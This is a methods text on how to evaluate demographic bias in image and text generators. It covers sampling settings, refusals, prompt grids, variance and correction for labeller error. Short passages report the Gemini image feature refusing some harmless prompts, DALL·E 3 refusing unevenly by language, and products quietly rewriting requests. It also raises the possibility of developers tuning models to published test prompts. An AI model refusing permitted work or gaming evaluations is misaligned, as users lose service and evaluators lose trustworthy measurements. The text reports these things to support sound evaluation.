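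Sometimes a system prompt affects the pictures even though there is no rewritten prompt to inspect. Some image models use a language model, with its own system prompt, to convert the user's prompt into numbers that guide the picture. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that removing this system prompt weakened gender associations in the numbers for plain occupations such as "A botanist". In the model SANA1.5, the pictures for these short prompts also became more varied, and their similarity score fell from 0.871 to 0.836. For long, detailed prompts the score stayed at 0.867. In Qwen-Image the changes were smaller, and pictures from the more detailed prompts became very slightly more alike. The system prompt seems to matter most when the user's prompt specifies the least, which is also when evaluators look for defaults.

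### Sampling settings in image models

Even an evaluator who runs an image model directly has to choose settings, and there is no neutral choice. Two matter especially in diffusion models. One is the number of steps in which the software removes the noise. The other is the *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

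guided prediction = with prompt + *w* × (with prompt − without prompt).

A larger *w* usually gives pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained models fixed and changed only such settings. Their measure of bias is the share of images that show the expected pairing, such as a lawyer who is a man:

ρ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ),

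where *f* is 1 if image *x*ᵢ shows the pairing and 0 if it doesn't. For the margin of error they used the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. It resembles the Wilson interval but uses exact binomial probabilities and comes out a little wider. For 29 out of 30 it runs from 83% to 99.9%.

When the number of steps was raised from 6 to 250, the share of men in Stable Diffusion v2.1's images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, a drop of about three quarters. Every setting had more than 600 usable images, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

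Labelling errors are a more serious worry. A second model judged gender by answering whether the person was male. Only 1.3% of lawyers were counted as women, so an error rate of one or two percent could account for much of that figure. Pictures made in very few steps are also cruder and may be harder to label. But the image quality score soon levelled off while the share of men kept rising, so poor quality probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

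The guidance scale had a similar effect in a smaller model that Roos and colleagues trained on a dataset of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With weak guidance and few steps, age and gender were less strongly linked in the model's outputs than in the dataset, and with strong guidance they were more strongly linked. Depending on the settings, an evaluator could report that the same trained model reduces or amplifies the bias in its data. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. A product that uses 20 steps to save money will show its users a different distribution.

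### The Gemini images of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chat app that generated pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after the launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was inappropriate, such as requests for a specific type of person or a historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.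 Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Imagen 2, its underlying image model, but didn't describe how the tuning worked, so the post doesn't establish whether prompt rewriting was responsible.

This product would have scored high for variety on a test that used only prompts like "football players", which don't specify a group. To catch the fault, evaluators also needed prompts whose wording or historical setting determines who should appear, and a count of refusals for each group. The pictures users shared show that the fault existed but not how common it was, and Raghavan gave no rates. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "robust evals" among other changes.

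### How OpenAI measured variety

A year later, OpenAI published measurements of both kinds in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The company gave prompts such as "a doctor" to its new image generator and to DALL·E 3, generated 20 images per prompt, and computed two measures of variety.

One was *Shannon entropy*,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of images in category *i*. On OpenAI's scale it runs from 0, when every image falls in one category, to 1, when all the categories are equally common. Ten men and ten women give 1, and nineteen men and one woman give 0.29. The other measure was the share of prompts whose 20 images included more than one category.

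| Pictures of single people | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, GPT-4o | Varied prompts, DALL·E 3 | Varied prompts, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |

The newer generator was more varied than DALL·E 3 on every row, but it still defaulted strongly to men and white people. Of its pictures of one person, 79% showed a man, down from 86% for DALL·E 3, and 67% showed a white person, down from 90%. Its pictures of groups were more balanced, with a gender entropy of 0.95.

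A mix of 79% men and 21% women has a gender entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27. The lower figure makes sense as an average over prompts, most of which gave nearly all men or nearly all women. The second measure is consistent with this, since all 20 pictures showed the same gender for 54% of the prompts. So a user who asks for one occupation repeatedly will see much less variety than the overall shares suggest.

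The share of varied prompts is an easy test to pass. If a prompt produces women only 5% of the time, 20 pictures have a 64% chance of including at least one woman, and the prompt then counts as varied. OpenAI notes that generating more images raises this share, so it can't be compared between studies that generated different numbers of images.

OpenAI also tested prompts that should give no variety, such as "The founding fathers". The pictures matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

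OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, concentrate on safety, including how often prompts written to break the rules lead to forbidden images. Neither contains measurements comparable to the March 2025 figures, such as entropy, the share of varied prompts or a breakdown by gender or race, so we can't tell whether the current generator is more varied or less.

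### Fresh sessions and recorded versions

If earlier requests affect later ones, a hundred pictures contain less information than they seem to. For *n* outputs in sessions of *m* each, with a correlation of *r* between outputs in the same session, the equivalent number of independent outputs is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If pictures from the same chat have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred pictures from ten chats give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The same problem can arise when a product makes several images from a single prompt, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 can in its thinking mode.

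The safest procedure is to generate each output in a fresh session. Wang and colleagues opened a new browser profile for every trial and a new chat for every question, switched off memory and personalisation, and spread the trials over several accounts. They also sent each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. Evaluators comparing countries can also collect their outputs close together in time. If they collect outputs about French farmers in March and Indian farmers in May, an update in April could look like a difference between France and India.

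*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that such updates can happen silently under the same model name. Different companies can also offer different systems under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared outputs from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta had released. The test checks whether texts from the two sources are about as similar to each other as texts from the same source, as they should be if the two distributions are the same. Eleven of the 31 services failed the test.

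*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies a cheaper check for text services that report token probabilities. The evaluator sends one short prompt at intervals and tracks the probabilities for a single output token. A shift may come from retraining, model compression, a new system prompt or different hardware. For images, an evaluator can rerun a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study. In either case, the report should give the date, exact version name, channel, settings and any rewritten prompts. Services may stop providing the rewritten prompts during a study. Urman and colleagues had to leave out xAI's image system because it began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt around March 2026.

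### Refusals are results

Suppose an evaluator requests 100 pictures of a farmers' protest in France and 100 of one in India, and counts the violent scenes.

| Result | France | India |
|---|---|---|
| Violent scene | 30 | 18 |
| Peaceful scene | 70 | 42 |
| Refused | 0 | 40 |

Dropping the refusals hides a difference between the two countries. Violence appears in 30% of the pictures for each (30 of 100 for France and 18 of 60 for India), but users who asked about India got no picture 40% of the time. The underlying model may also treat the countries differently. If a filter blocked the 40 missing pictures, the share of Indian scenes the model drew with violence could be anywhere from 18%, if all the blocked pictures were peaceful, to 58%, if all were violent. The evaluator can't narrow that range without access to the blocked images.

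Real refusals can be just as uneven. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 blocked 72% of political prompts about China in simplified Chinese, 66% of those about Taiwan in traditional Chinese and 50% of those about Russia in Russian, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. The language changed along with the country, so either could have contributed. Imagen 4 refused nothing, and GPT-Image-1.5 refused less than DALL·E 3, with no major differences of this kind.

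These figures count a prompt as blocked only if every attempt failed, which for DALL·E 3 meant 25 attempts. Retrying hides most refusals. If a system randomly refuses a prompt half the time, five attempts will all fail only 3% of the time, and otherwise the record will show a picture with no sign of any refusals. Evaluators should log the first attempt separately. OpenAI's comparison with DALL·E 3 has a related gap, because some prompts never reached the image model and OpenAI rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%.

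The count also depends on which safety layers are switched on. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on prompts adapted from deliberate attacks, the image filters alone wrongly blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests, and adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the figures were 0.4% and 0.7%.

A newer system may change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI, for example, trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. If it changed a request for a violent protest into one for a peaceful march, an evaluator who counted only pictures and refusals would record a success. Evaluators therefore need a third category for pictures that don't show what the prompt requested.

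## How should the wording of the prompt be varied?

After choosing which system to sample, an evaluator can vary a prompt such as "Write a short story about a farmer in India" in four ways, each to answer a different question.

| Change | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Tell a brief story about a farmer in India" | Is the finding stable? |
| Group swap | "Write a short story about a farmer in France" | Does the model depict the groups differently? |
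| Prompt family | "Write a job reference for a farmer in India" | Does the finding depend on the task? |
| Added detail | "Write a short story about a woman farmer in India" | What does the model supply when the detail is missing? |

### What each change tests

Paraphrasing a prompt often changes the distribution of outputs, though it shouldn't. Vladimirova and colleagues cite earlier work in which "a person" and "one person" produced different demographic mixes in the image models SDXL and DALL·E 3. But some change will appear even when the same wording is repeated. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight language models whether they agreed with statements of stereotypes. Answers differed across three equivalent wordings of the question for 10.5% of the statements, compared with 6.3% when the same wording was used three times. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording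 was therefore noise from repetition, even at temperature 0.

Deciding what counts as a paraphrase also takes judgement. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had language models rate places on topics such as residents' intelligence, then tried four rewordings meant to keep the meaning. One reversed the scale, so that 0 became the highest rating. With that change, GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61%.

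*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Desimone and Alonso Alemany, 2026) keeps a scenario fixed and changes only the words that describe the person, for example by mentioning a disability, because some bias is visible only in comparison. "Inspiring" is harmless in any one story, but it may be a sign of bias if the model uses it for disabled people where it would call others "reliable". The paper also sets aside expressions that belong to the group itself, such as "sign language". Likewise, an evaluator who swaps India for France should expect rupees to become euros and not count that change as bias.

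Tests that swap identity details also need a baseline. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports how often language models that grade call-centre staff reversed a judgement when identity details changed. The rates were almost the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku (10.57%) and DeepSeek-R1 (10.88%), but in the baseline runs Claude never reversed a judgement, while DeepSeek did so 9.00% of the time. Nearly all of DeepSeek's apparent response to identity could therefore be noise.

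Changing the prompt family matters most when an evaluator wants to generalise or to rank models. When Gan and colleagues tested the same stereotypes in four task formats, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order in the ranking. The ranking was mostly stable across equivalent wordings of one task.

Adding a detail to the prompt shows what the model depicts by default. If "a woman farmer" gives very different pictures from "a farmer", and "a man farmer" gives nearly the same ones, the model was already depicting the farmer as a man. The IMPLICIT-Bench study used its neutral, male and female versions of each scene in this way.

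### Crossing the changes in a grid

The safest way to combine these changes is a grid, in which every version of one change appears with every version of the others. The audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by Vladimirova and colleagues, which found opposite results for memos and stories, used such a grid. It combined groups, occupations (chief executive, nurse, engineer and teacher), prompt families and paraphrases into 320 prompts, each of which named the group explicitly, as in "a woman who is Muslim". The model wrote ten texts for each prompt, five at a temperature of 0.2 and five at 0.7, for a total of 3,200. The audit counted a text as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve words, including "submissive", "radical", "traditional" and "quiet".

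| Texts with a stereotype keyword | Job applicant | Story | Workplace incident | Staff memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| Christian women | 3% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6% | 1% |

Each cell holds 200 texts. Moving down a column changes only the group, and moving along a row changes only the task.

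In stories, the rates for Muslim and Christian men differ by 2 points, while switching from stories to memos lowers the rate for Muslim men by 19 points. If someone had skipped the grid and compared only stories about Muslim men (23%) with memos about Christian men (0.5%), the 22.5-point gap would look like strong evidence of prejudice against Muslims. They couldn't tell from those two cells that nearly all of the gap comes from the task.

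The grid also shows whether the effect of a swap depends on the task. The rate is higher for Christian men as job applicants but higher for Muslim men in workplace incidents. Averaging over the four families gives 8.0% for Christian men and 10.4% for Muslim men, which hides this reversal.

Swapping one detail in a prompt can accidentally change another. For example, exchanging the names of two people also changes who comes first. Vladimirova and colleagues tested this by asking a Mistral model to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant. They tried every combination of both name orders, five paraphrases, two temperatures and three sets of clues about hobbies and travel, and drew five answers from each.

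In one higher-temperature condition, the share of answers that made Philippe the manager ranged from 0% to 60% across the ten combinations of paraphrase and name order. The paper presents this as a sign of how much those choices matter, but with only five answers per combination, chance could easily produce the same range. If the true share were 28% (the observed average) for every combination, about one combination in five would never make Philippe the manager, and about one in seven would do so at least three times out of five. At the lower temperature, Elena's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Chance alone would produce a range that wide only about 7% of the time, so the wording probably mattered there.

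### How many wordings, and how many draws of each?

Suppose an evaluator wants the average share of some trait over all the reasonable ways of wording a request. Each prompt has its own true share, and these shares scatter around the average with a standard deviation of τ (tau). Averaging over *m* prompts chosen at random leaves a variance of τ²/*m*. Chance in generation adds a variance of σ² (sigma squared) for a single output, and averaging over *m* prompts with *n* draws each reduces it to σ²/(*mn*). The variance of the estimated average is the sum:

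τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mn*).

More draws per prompt shrink only the second term.

For example, a study might generate 500 outputs from prompts whose true shares average one half, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The variance between prompts, τ², is then 0.15² = 0.0225. A yes-or-no trait with an average share of one half has a total variance of 0.25, so the variance within prompts, σ², is 0.25 − 0.0225 = 0.2275.

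| Prompts × draws | First term | Second term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 500 | 0.0225 | 0.000455 | 15.2 points |
| 10 × 50 | 0.00225 | 0.000455 | 5.2 points |
| 50 × 10 | 0.00045 | 0.000455 | 3.0 points |
| 250 × 2 | 0.00009 | 0.000455 | 2.3 points |
| 500 × 1 | 0.000045 | 0.000455 | 2.2 points |

An evaluator who draws 500 outputs from one prompt and ignores the first term will report a standard error of about 2 points, but the true standard error is seven times as large. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the *fixed-effect fallacy*, in which a researcher picks one example from many and analyses the data as if no other could have been picked.

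Gan and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake by repeatedly drawing small samples from 72,000 answers per model. The estimated bias score was off by an average of 10.6 points when all 200 answers came from a single template, compared with 1.9 points when they were spread across all the templates. The templates differ in task, role and tone as well as wording, so the 10.6-point error isn't due to wording alone.

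One draw from each of 500 prompts gives the smallest error in the table, but it can't separate the two sources of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study with one run per question and wording, could report its figure for the effect of wording only as an upper limit. Two draws per prompt solve this at almost no loss of precision. If good paraphrases take effort to write and check, more draws make sense. The best number per prompt is

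*n* = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a prompt / cost of a draw).

In the example, σ/τ is about 3.2, so if adding a new prompt takes as much effort as ten draws, it is best to take about ten draws from each prompt.

The standard deviation of the observed shares tends to overestimate τ, because chance adds to the variation between prompts. With ten draws per prompt, the observed shares in the example would have a variance of about 0.0225 + 0.2275/10, or a standard deviation of 21 points instead of 15. To correct for this, the evaluator can subtract an estimate of σ²/*n* from the observed variance and take the square root.

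The true τ varies greatly from case to case. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models multiple-choice questions about fairness in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they listed the answers and whether the model gave its choice before or after its reasons. Format typically explained 55% to 90% of the variance in a model's score, depending on the measure.

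This result is less alarming than it sounds. Each score is an average over at least 200 questions, which removes most of the noise between repeated runs, so little besides format can change the score. With 22 formats and five runs of each, format would appear to explain about 19% of the variance even if it had no effect. The scores also often changed only modestly. One model's score for bias about disability ranged from −0.005 to 0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues count that as a reversal of direction, though −0.005 is practically zero.

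Other studies find that prompt wording has little effect. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety benchmark to prompt wording and 43.8% to the choice of the model that judged the answers. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), gaps between groups on questions about photographs mostly persisted across two paraphrases, with a few large exceptions.

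The prompt's effect can depend on which trait of the outputs is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 draws each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variance in their number. Several prompts added an example or a persona, so paraphrase alone would explain less than 36%.

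Messing advises running a small pilot, estimating the sources of variance, and spending the budget on the largest. In the safety benchmark, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

Whether to count variation between prompts as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If an evaluator claims only that a model gave women 40% of the roles on these fifty prompts, the only source of error is chance in generation. A claim about how the model depicts women in general must also account for variation between prompts, which widens the interval.

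The choice of wordings affects comparisons between groups less if every group gets the same paraphrases. A wording that invites colourful language will probably do so for both Indian and French farmers, so most of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Suppose the two groups' true shares have a correlation of 0.8 across wordings. With ten wordings and 50 draws per group from each, the standard error of the gap is about 4.3 points if both groups share the wordings and 7.4 if each has its own ten. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to comparisons between models and adds that the benefit is lost unless the analysis keeps each prompt's results together.

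### Which of the audit's verdicts hold up?

With a threshold of 5% for the worst group's rate, the model fails on job applicants (6.5%), stories (23%) and workplace incidents (13%), but passes on memos (4%).

The rates of 6.5% and 4% are hardly distinguishable. The first is 13 texts out of 200, with a 95% interval of 3.8% to 10.8%, and the second is 8 out of 200, with an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. Both intervals include the alarm line. The rates differ by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.

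Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because each set of 200 texts comes from only 20 prompts. About nine of the 13 job-applicant texts with a keyword came from the lower temperature, where the five texts generated from each prompt are likely to be similar, so as few as two prompts could have produced all nine.

The 23% for stories is much more reliable. Its interval is 18% to 29% if the texts are independent. In the worst case, all ten draws from a prompt agree and the 200 texts provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, but the interval still starts at about 10%. The 13% for workplace incidents is less reliable, since its interval starts at 9% if the texts are independent and at 4% in the worst case.

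Taking the worst of four groups biases the rate upward, because the group with the highest observed rate tends to be one whose sample came out high by chance. If all four groups had a true rate of 4%, the worst observed rate would average about 5.4%, and at least one group would exceed the 5% line in 55% of audits. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects the common measures of differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest. They recommend using the variance across groups and subtracting the variance due to sampling. In the stories, the four rates have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Sampling accounts for nearly half of the variance, and subtracting it reduces the standard deviation to 3.0 points.

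The comparison with random seeds is the weakest part of the audit. The range of 9.4% to 12.5% comes from a separate run with one paraphrase per family. Each rate combines all four families and is based on 32 texts per group, so 9.4% is three texts and 12.5% is four. A difference of one text is weak evidence of how much seeds matter, and the range isn't comparable with the range across families, where each rate is based on 200 texts.

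The difference between stories and memos is far too large to be due to chance, and length explains little of it. Stories were about 30% longer than memos, which alone would raise a 4% rate in memos to about 5% in stories. The crude word list matters more, because it can count a story that mentions a quiet street or a traditional meal, which a story can easily do without stereotyping anyone.

The audit therefore shows that this model uses the listed words often in stories and much less often in memos. Under the 5% rule, the model clearly fails on stories, but its pass on memos is uncertain because, given the data, the true rate could be above 5%.

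### Whose requests does the list stand for?

Any list of prompts looks arbitrary. Another evaluator might have left out stories and added recipes or legal advice, and sampling more outputs from the same list wouldn't show which choice was right. The two-level formula doesn't help either, because it assumes the prompts are a random sample from a population that nobody has specified.

The best reply is to name that population. The right weights for the prompt families then depend on what its members ask for. Suppose a personnel department uses Qwen for job profiles half of the time, memos 40% of the time and incident reports the other 10%. The stereotype rate for Muslim men would be

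0.5 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.1 × 13% = 3.7%,

and for Christian men 3.9%. In an app that only writes stories, the rates would be 23% and 21%. With equal weights they are 10.4% and 8.0%, but that average describes no particular users. Gan and colleagues say so about their own benchmark, where equal weights stand for coverage of many conditions and not for how often people use them. For this reason, evaluators should report each family separately, so that readers can apply weights of their own.

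A list of wordings can also come from real requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers used filters and a language model to select the English prompts about political issues, and then the 8,700 of those that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced each prompt's topic with a blank and removed any slant, but left the rest unchanged, including misspellings such as "poeem". This yielded 3,916 different templates. The researchers also grouped the political prompts by subject and extracted 212 issues, such as capitalism and AI regulation. Combining every template with every issue in neutral, positive and negative form gave about 2.49 million prompts.

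The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and generated five texts from each prompt, for a total of 5,000 texts per model for each version of an issue. Even if the true share varied across templates with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average share would be only about 1 point.

With neutral prompts, each of the eight models took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, usually taking a neutral stance on 69 of them and a favourable or critical one on the other 111. The positive and negative versions of the prompt add a detail, the stance to take. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 issues when asked for favourable ones, and mostly critical texts on 197 when asked for critical ones. The more often it wrote wholly favourable texts by default, the less often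 it wrote wholly critical ones on request.

IssueBench measures opinions on issues, but evaluators could fill the same kind of template with the names of groups or places. The resulting prompts would share some of IssueBench's limits. The five collections come from particular groups of early users, and the templates are only in English. Röttger and colleagues also removed duplicates, so the benchmark covers the variety of real requests but not how often people make them. Filling every template with every issue also creates prompts that hardly anyone would write, such as a request for a "very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust.

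### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues accept that evaluators will keep choosing different prompts, and propose that they disclose their choices in a standard form. The form, called a *Fairness Card*, covers the system tested, its intended use, the harms and groups considered, the test protocol, the measures and pass marks, any steps taken to reduce bias, and plans for monitoring after release. The protocol section records the prompt families, paraphrases, group swaps, seeds, draws per prompt, sampling settings and treatment of refusals. A short card is enough for a research paper, but a company's card also has to describe the system prompt, filters and other parts of the deployed system.

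The *Fairness Card* (2026) for the Qwen audit identifies the copy of the model and the fixed system prompt, and warns against drawing conclusions about products.

Vladimirova and colleagues raise the objection that a company could fill in every field of the card, continue as before and cite it as proof of fairness. They reply that the card standardises what evaluators disclose, not what counts as fair, so it makes disagreements visible. They concede that a company could still choose flattering prompts.

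Their own card discloses enough detail to work out that each cell has 200 texts from 20 prompts and that the seed results differ by one text. Yet it marks 6.5% as "flagged" and 4% as "not flagged" without a margin of error, although they recommend reporting uncertainty. The card's stated reason for the 5% threshold is that it is lenient and produces opposite verdicts for stories and memos. The model would have failed in all four families with a 3% threshold and passed in all four with a 25% threshold. A complete card can still contain a poorly supported verdict, so someone has to check the reasoning as well as the fields.

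Another drawback of disclosure is that a developer can train a model to do well on the published prompts. Evaluators can check for this with new paraphrases, since a model tuned to the exact wording should look less biased on the original prompts than on the new ones. *Seeing Is Locating* ran this test on GPT-6 Luna and another closed model with its four rewordings, and found no sign of such tuning in either. An evaluator can also publish most of the prompts and hold some back for later tests.

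## How are pictures and texts turned into data that can be counted?

Before anyone can count what 1,000 pictures of farmers show, a *labeller*, which can be a person or a program, has to record what is in each one. Generating more pictures reduces the error due to chance but doesn't correct the labeller's mistakes, so in a large study those mistakes can easily be the bigger problem.

### Programs that label pictures and texts

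Many studies of people in pictures use a *face-attribute classifier*, a program such as the commonly used FairFace or DeepFace that estimates gender, race or age from a face. The program first has to find a face. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with different emotions and replaced every picture in which the software found no face. Prompts for a fearful person needed the most replacements, because several models often drew people covering their faces with their hands. Cartoon-like pictures were also excluded. The results therefore describe only photorealistic pictures with visible faces.

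CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can label pictures by anything a phrase can describe. It converts a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To label gender, an evaluator can compare each picture with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and choose the phrase that matches more closely.

CLIP scores work much better for objects than for places. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected over 65,000 judgements of real and generated pictures from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. When the CLIP score for an object such as a car passed a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, raters in all three regions nearly always agreed that the object was there. But the CLIP score for a region's name poorly predicted whether raters thought a picture represented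 that region. Generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia tended to be strongly stereotyped, yet they could score 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs. An evaluator who used this score to judge how well a model depicts Africa might reward the model for stereotypes.

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so the evaluator can ask about almost anything. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each person to exactly one of five categories (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other), with no option for "unclear". To make the faces easier to classify, they also ended every image prompt by asking for a neutral expression, a clean background and the style of an ID photo. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the surroundings in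 which many stereotypes appear, and few users want pictures in this style. Vision-language models are also better at judging some traits than others. Dai and colleagues found that model scores correlated with human scores at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 to 0.60 for other categories.

For text, the simplest labeller is a word list, like the twelve stereotype keywords in the Qwen audit. Anyone can check how it works, but it counts harmless uses of its words and misses synonyms. For example, a list that contains "submissive" but not "meek" will miss "meek". A language model can use context, but it needs the same checks as any other labeller.

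### People as labellers

Human coders can use context too, and they can say when a picture is unclear. The usual check is to have two people label the same pictures separately and compute *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Subtracting chance agreement matters most when one label is very common. Two coders who each label 90% of pictures "man" would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

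People often disagree about the race of a person in a picture. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of people in a large collection of web images, kappa between human coders was 0.654 for perceived race or ethnicity, only slightly higher than between the coders and a classifier. For *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled 600 generated images, and they disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with the best program. A better program wouldn't solve this, because a single portrait often doesn't give enough information to decide.

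Where raters live also affects how they judge pictures. Hall and colleagues found that people outside a region often accepted stereotypes as representative of it, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia or rudimentary buildings for Africa, when people in the region did not. People in the region were more willing to accept ordinary scenes with few distinctive features. Each picture had three raters, one in each region, so two outsiders could outvote the only rater from the region shown. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes and recommend comparing insiders' and outsiders' views.

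### Correcting for a labeller's errors

For a yes-or-no trait, two numbers describe how accurate a labeller is. *Sensitivity* is the share of pictures with the trait that it labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of pictures without the trait that it labels correctly. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictured farmers are women, and a labeller correctly identifies 90% of the women and 90% of the men. The labeller finds 90 of the women but also labels 90 of the 900 men as women. That makes 180 in total, so a true share of 10% appears as 18%. This distortion is greatest for rare traits, because so many pictures without the trait can be mislabelled.

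Solving the equation for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, or 10%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, introduced the correction to work on generative models under the name CLEAM. They paid online workers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and also collected labels for about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. The labels gave them a close approximation of the true shares.

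One of the generators, StyleGAN2, produced women 64.2% of the time. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%. A second classifier, with 86% accuracy, estimated it at 53.2%, which made a skewed generator look almost balanced. This weaker classifier recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, so it would label only 44% of a balanced generator's outputs as women. The correction brought both estimates to within two percentage points of the true share.

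Errors aren't always this large. When Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "an individual", CLIP labelled 20.3% of the results as women, while the true share was 18.6%. Asking for "a person" instead raised the true share to 54.8%, so the wording affected the result far more than the labelling error did.

If a labeller is equally accurate for two groups, its errors make the difference between them look smaller. With sensitivity and specificity at 90%, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8. Unequal accuracy is more dangerous because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model puts a run-down house in 10% of its farm pictures for both France and India. The labeller catches 90% of these houses in both countries, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other French pictures and 20% of the other Indian ones. The observed shares are then 13.5% for France and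 27% for India, and generating more pictures would only make the false gap look more certain. The evaluator can fix this by measuring the labeller's error rates separately for each country and using them to correct that country's share, which gives 10% for both.

The same problem could affect the gap between stories and memos in the Qwen audit, where 23% of stories about Muslim men and 4% of memos contained a keyword. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the keyword list caught 60% of the texts with stereotypes in both formats, but also flagged 20% of the stories and 1% of the memos without them. The true rates of stereotyping would then be 7.5% for stories and 5.1% for memos. Evaluators should therefore check some texts by hand in every prompt family.

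*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. If they are 60% and 50%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the estimate by ten points. The corrected share can also be negative. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, an observed share of 5% gives about −6%, a sign that the sample is too small or the error rates are wrong.

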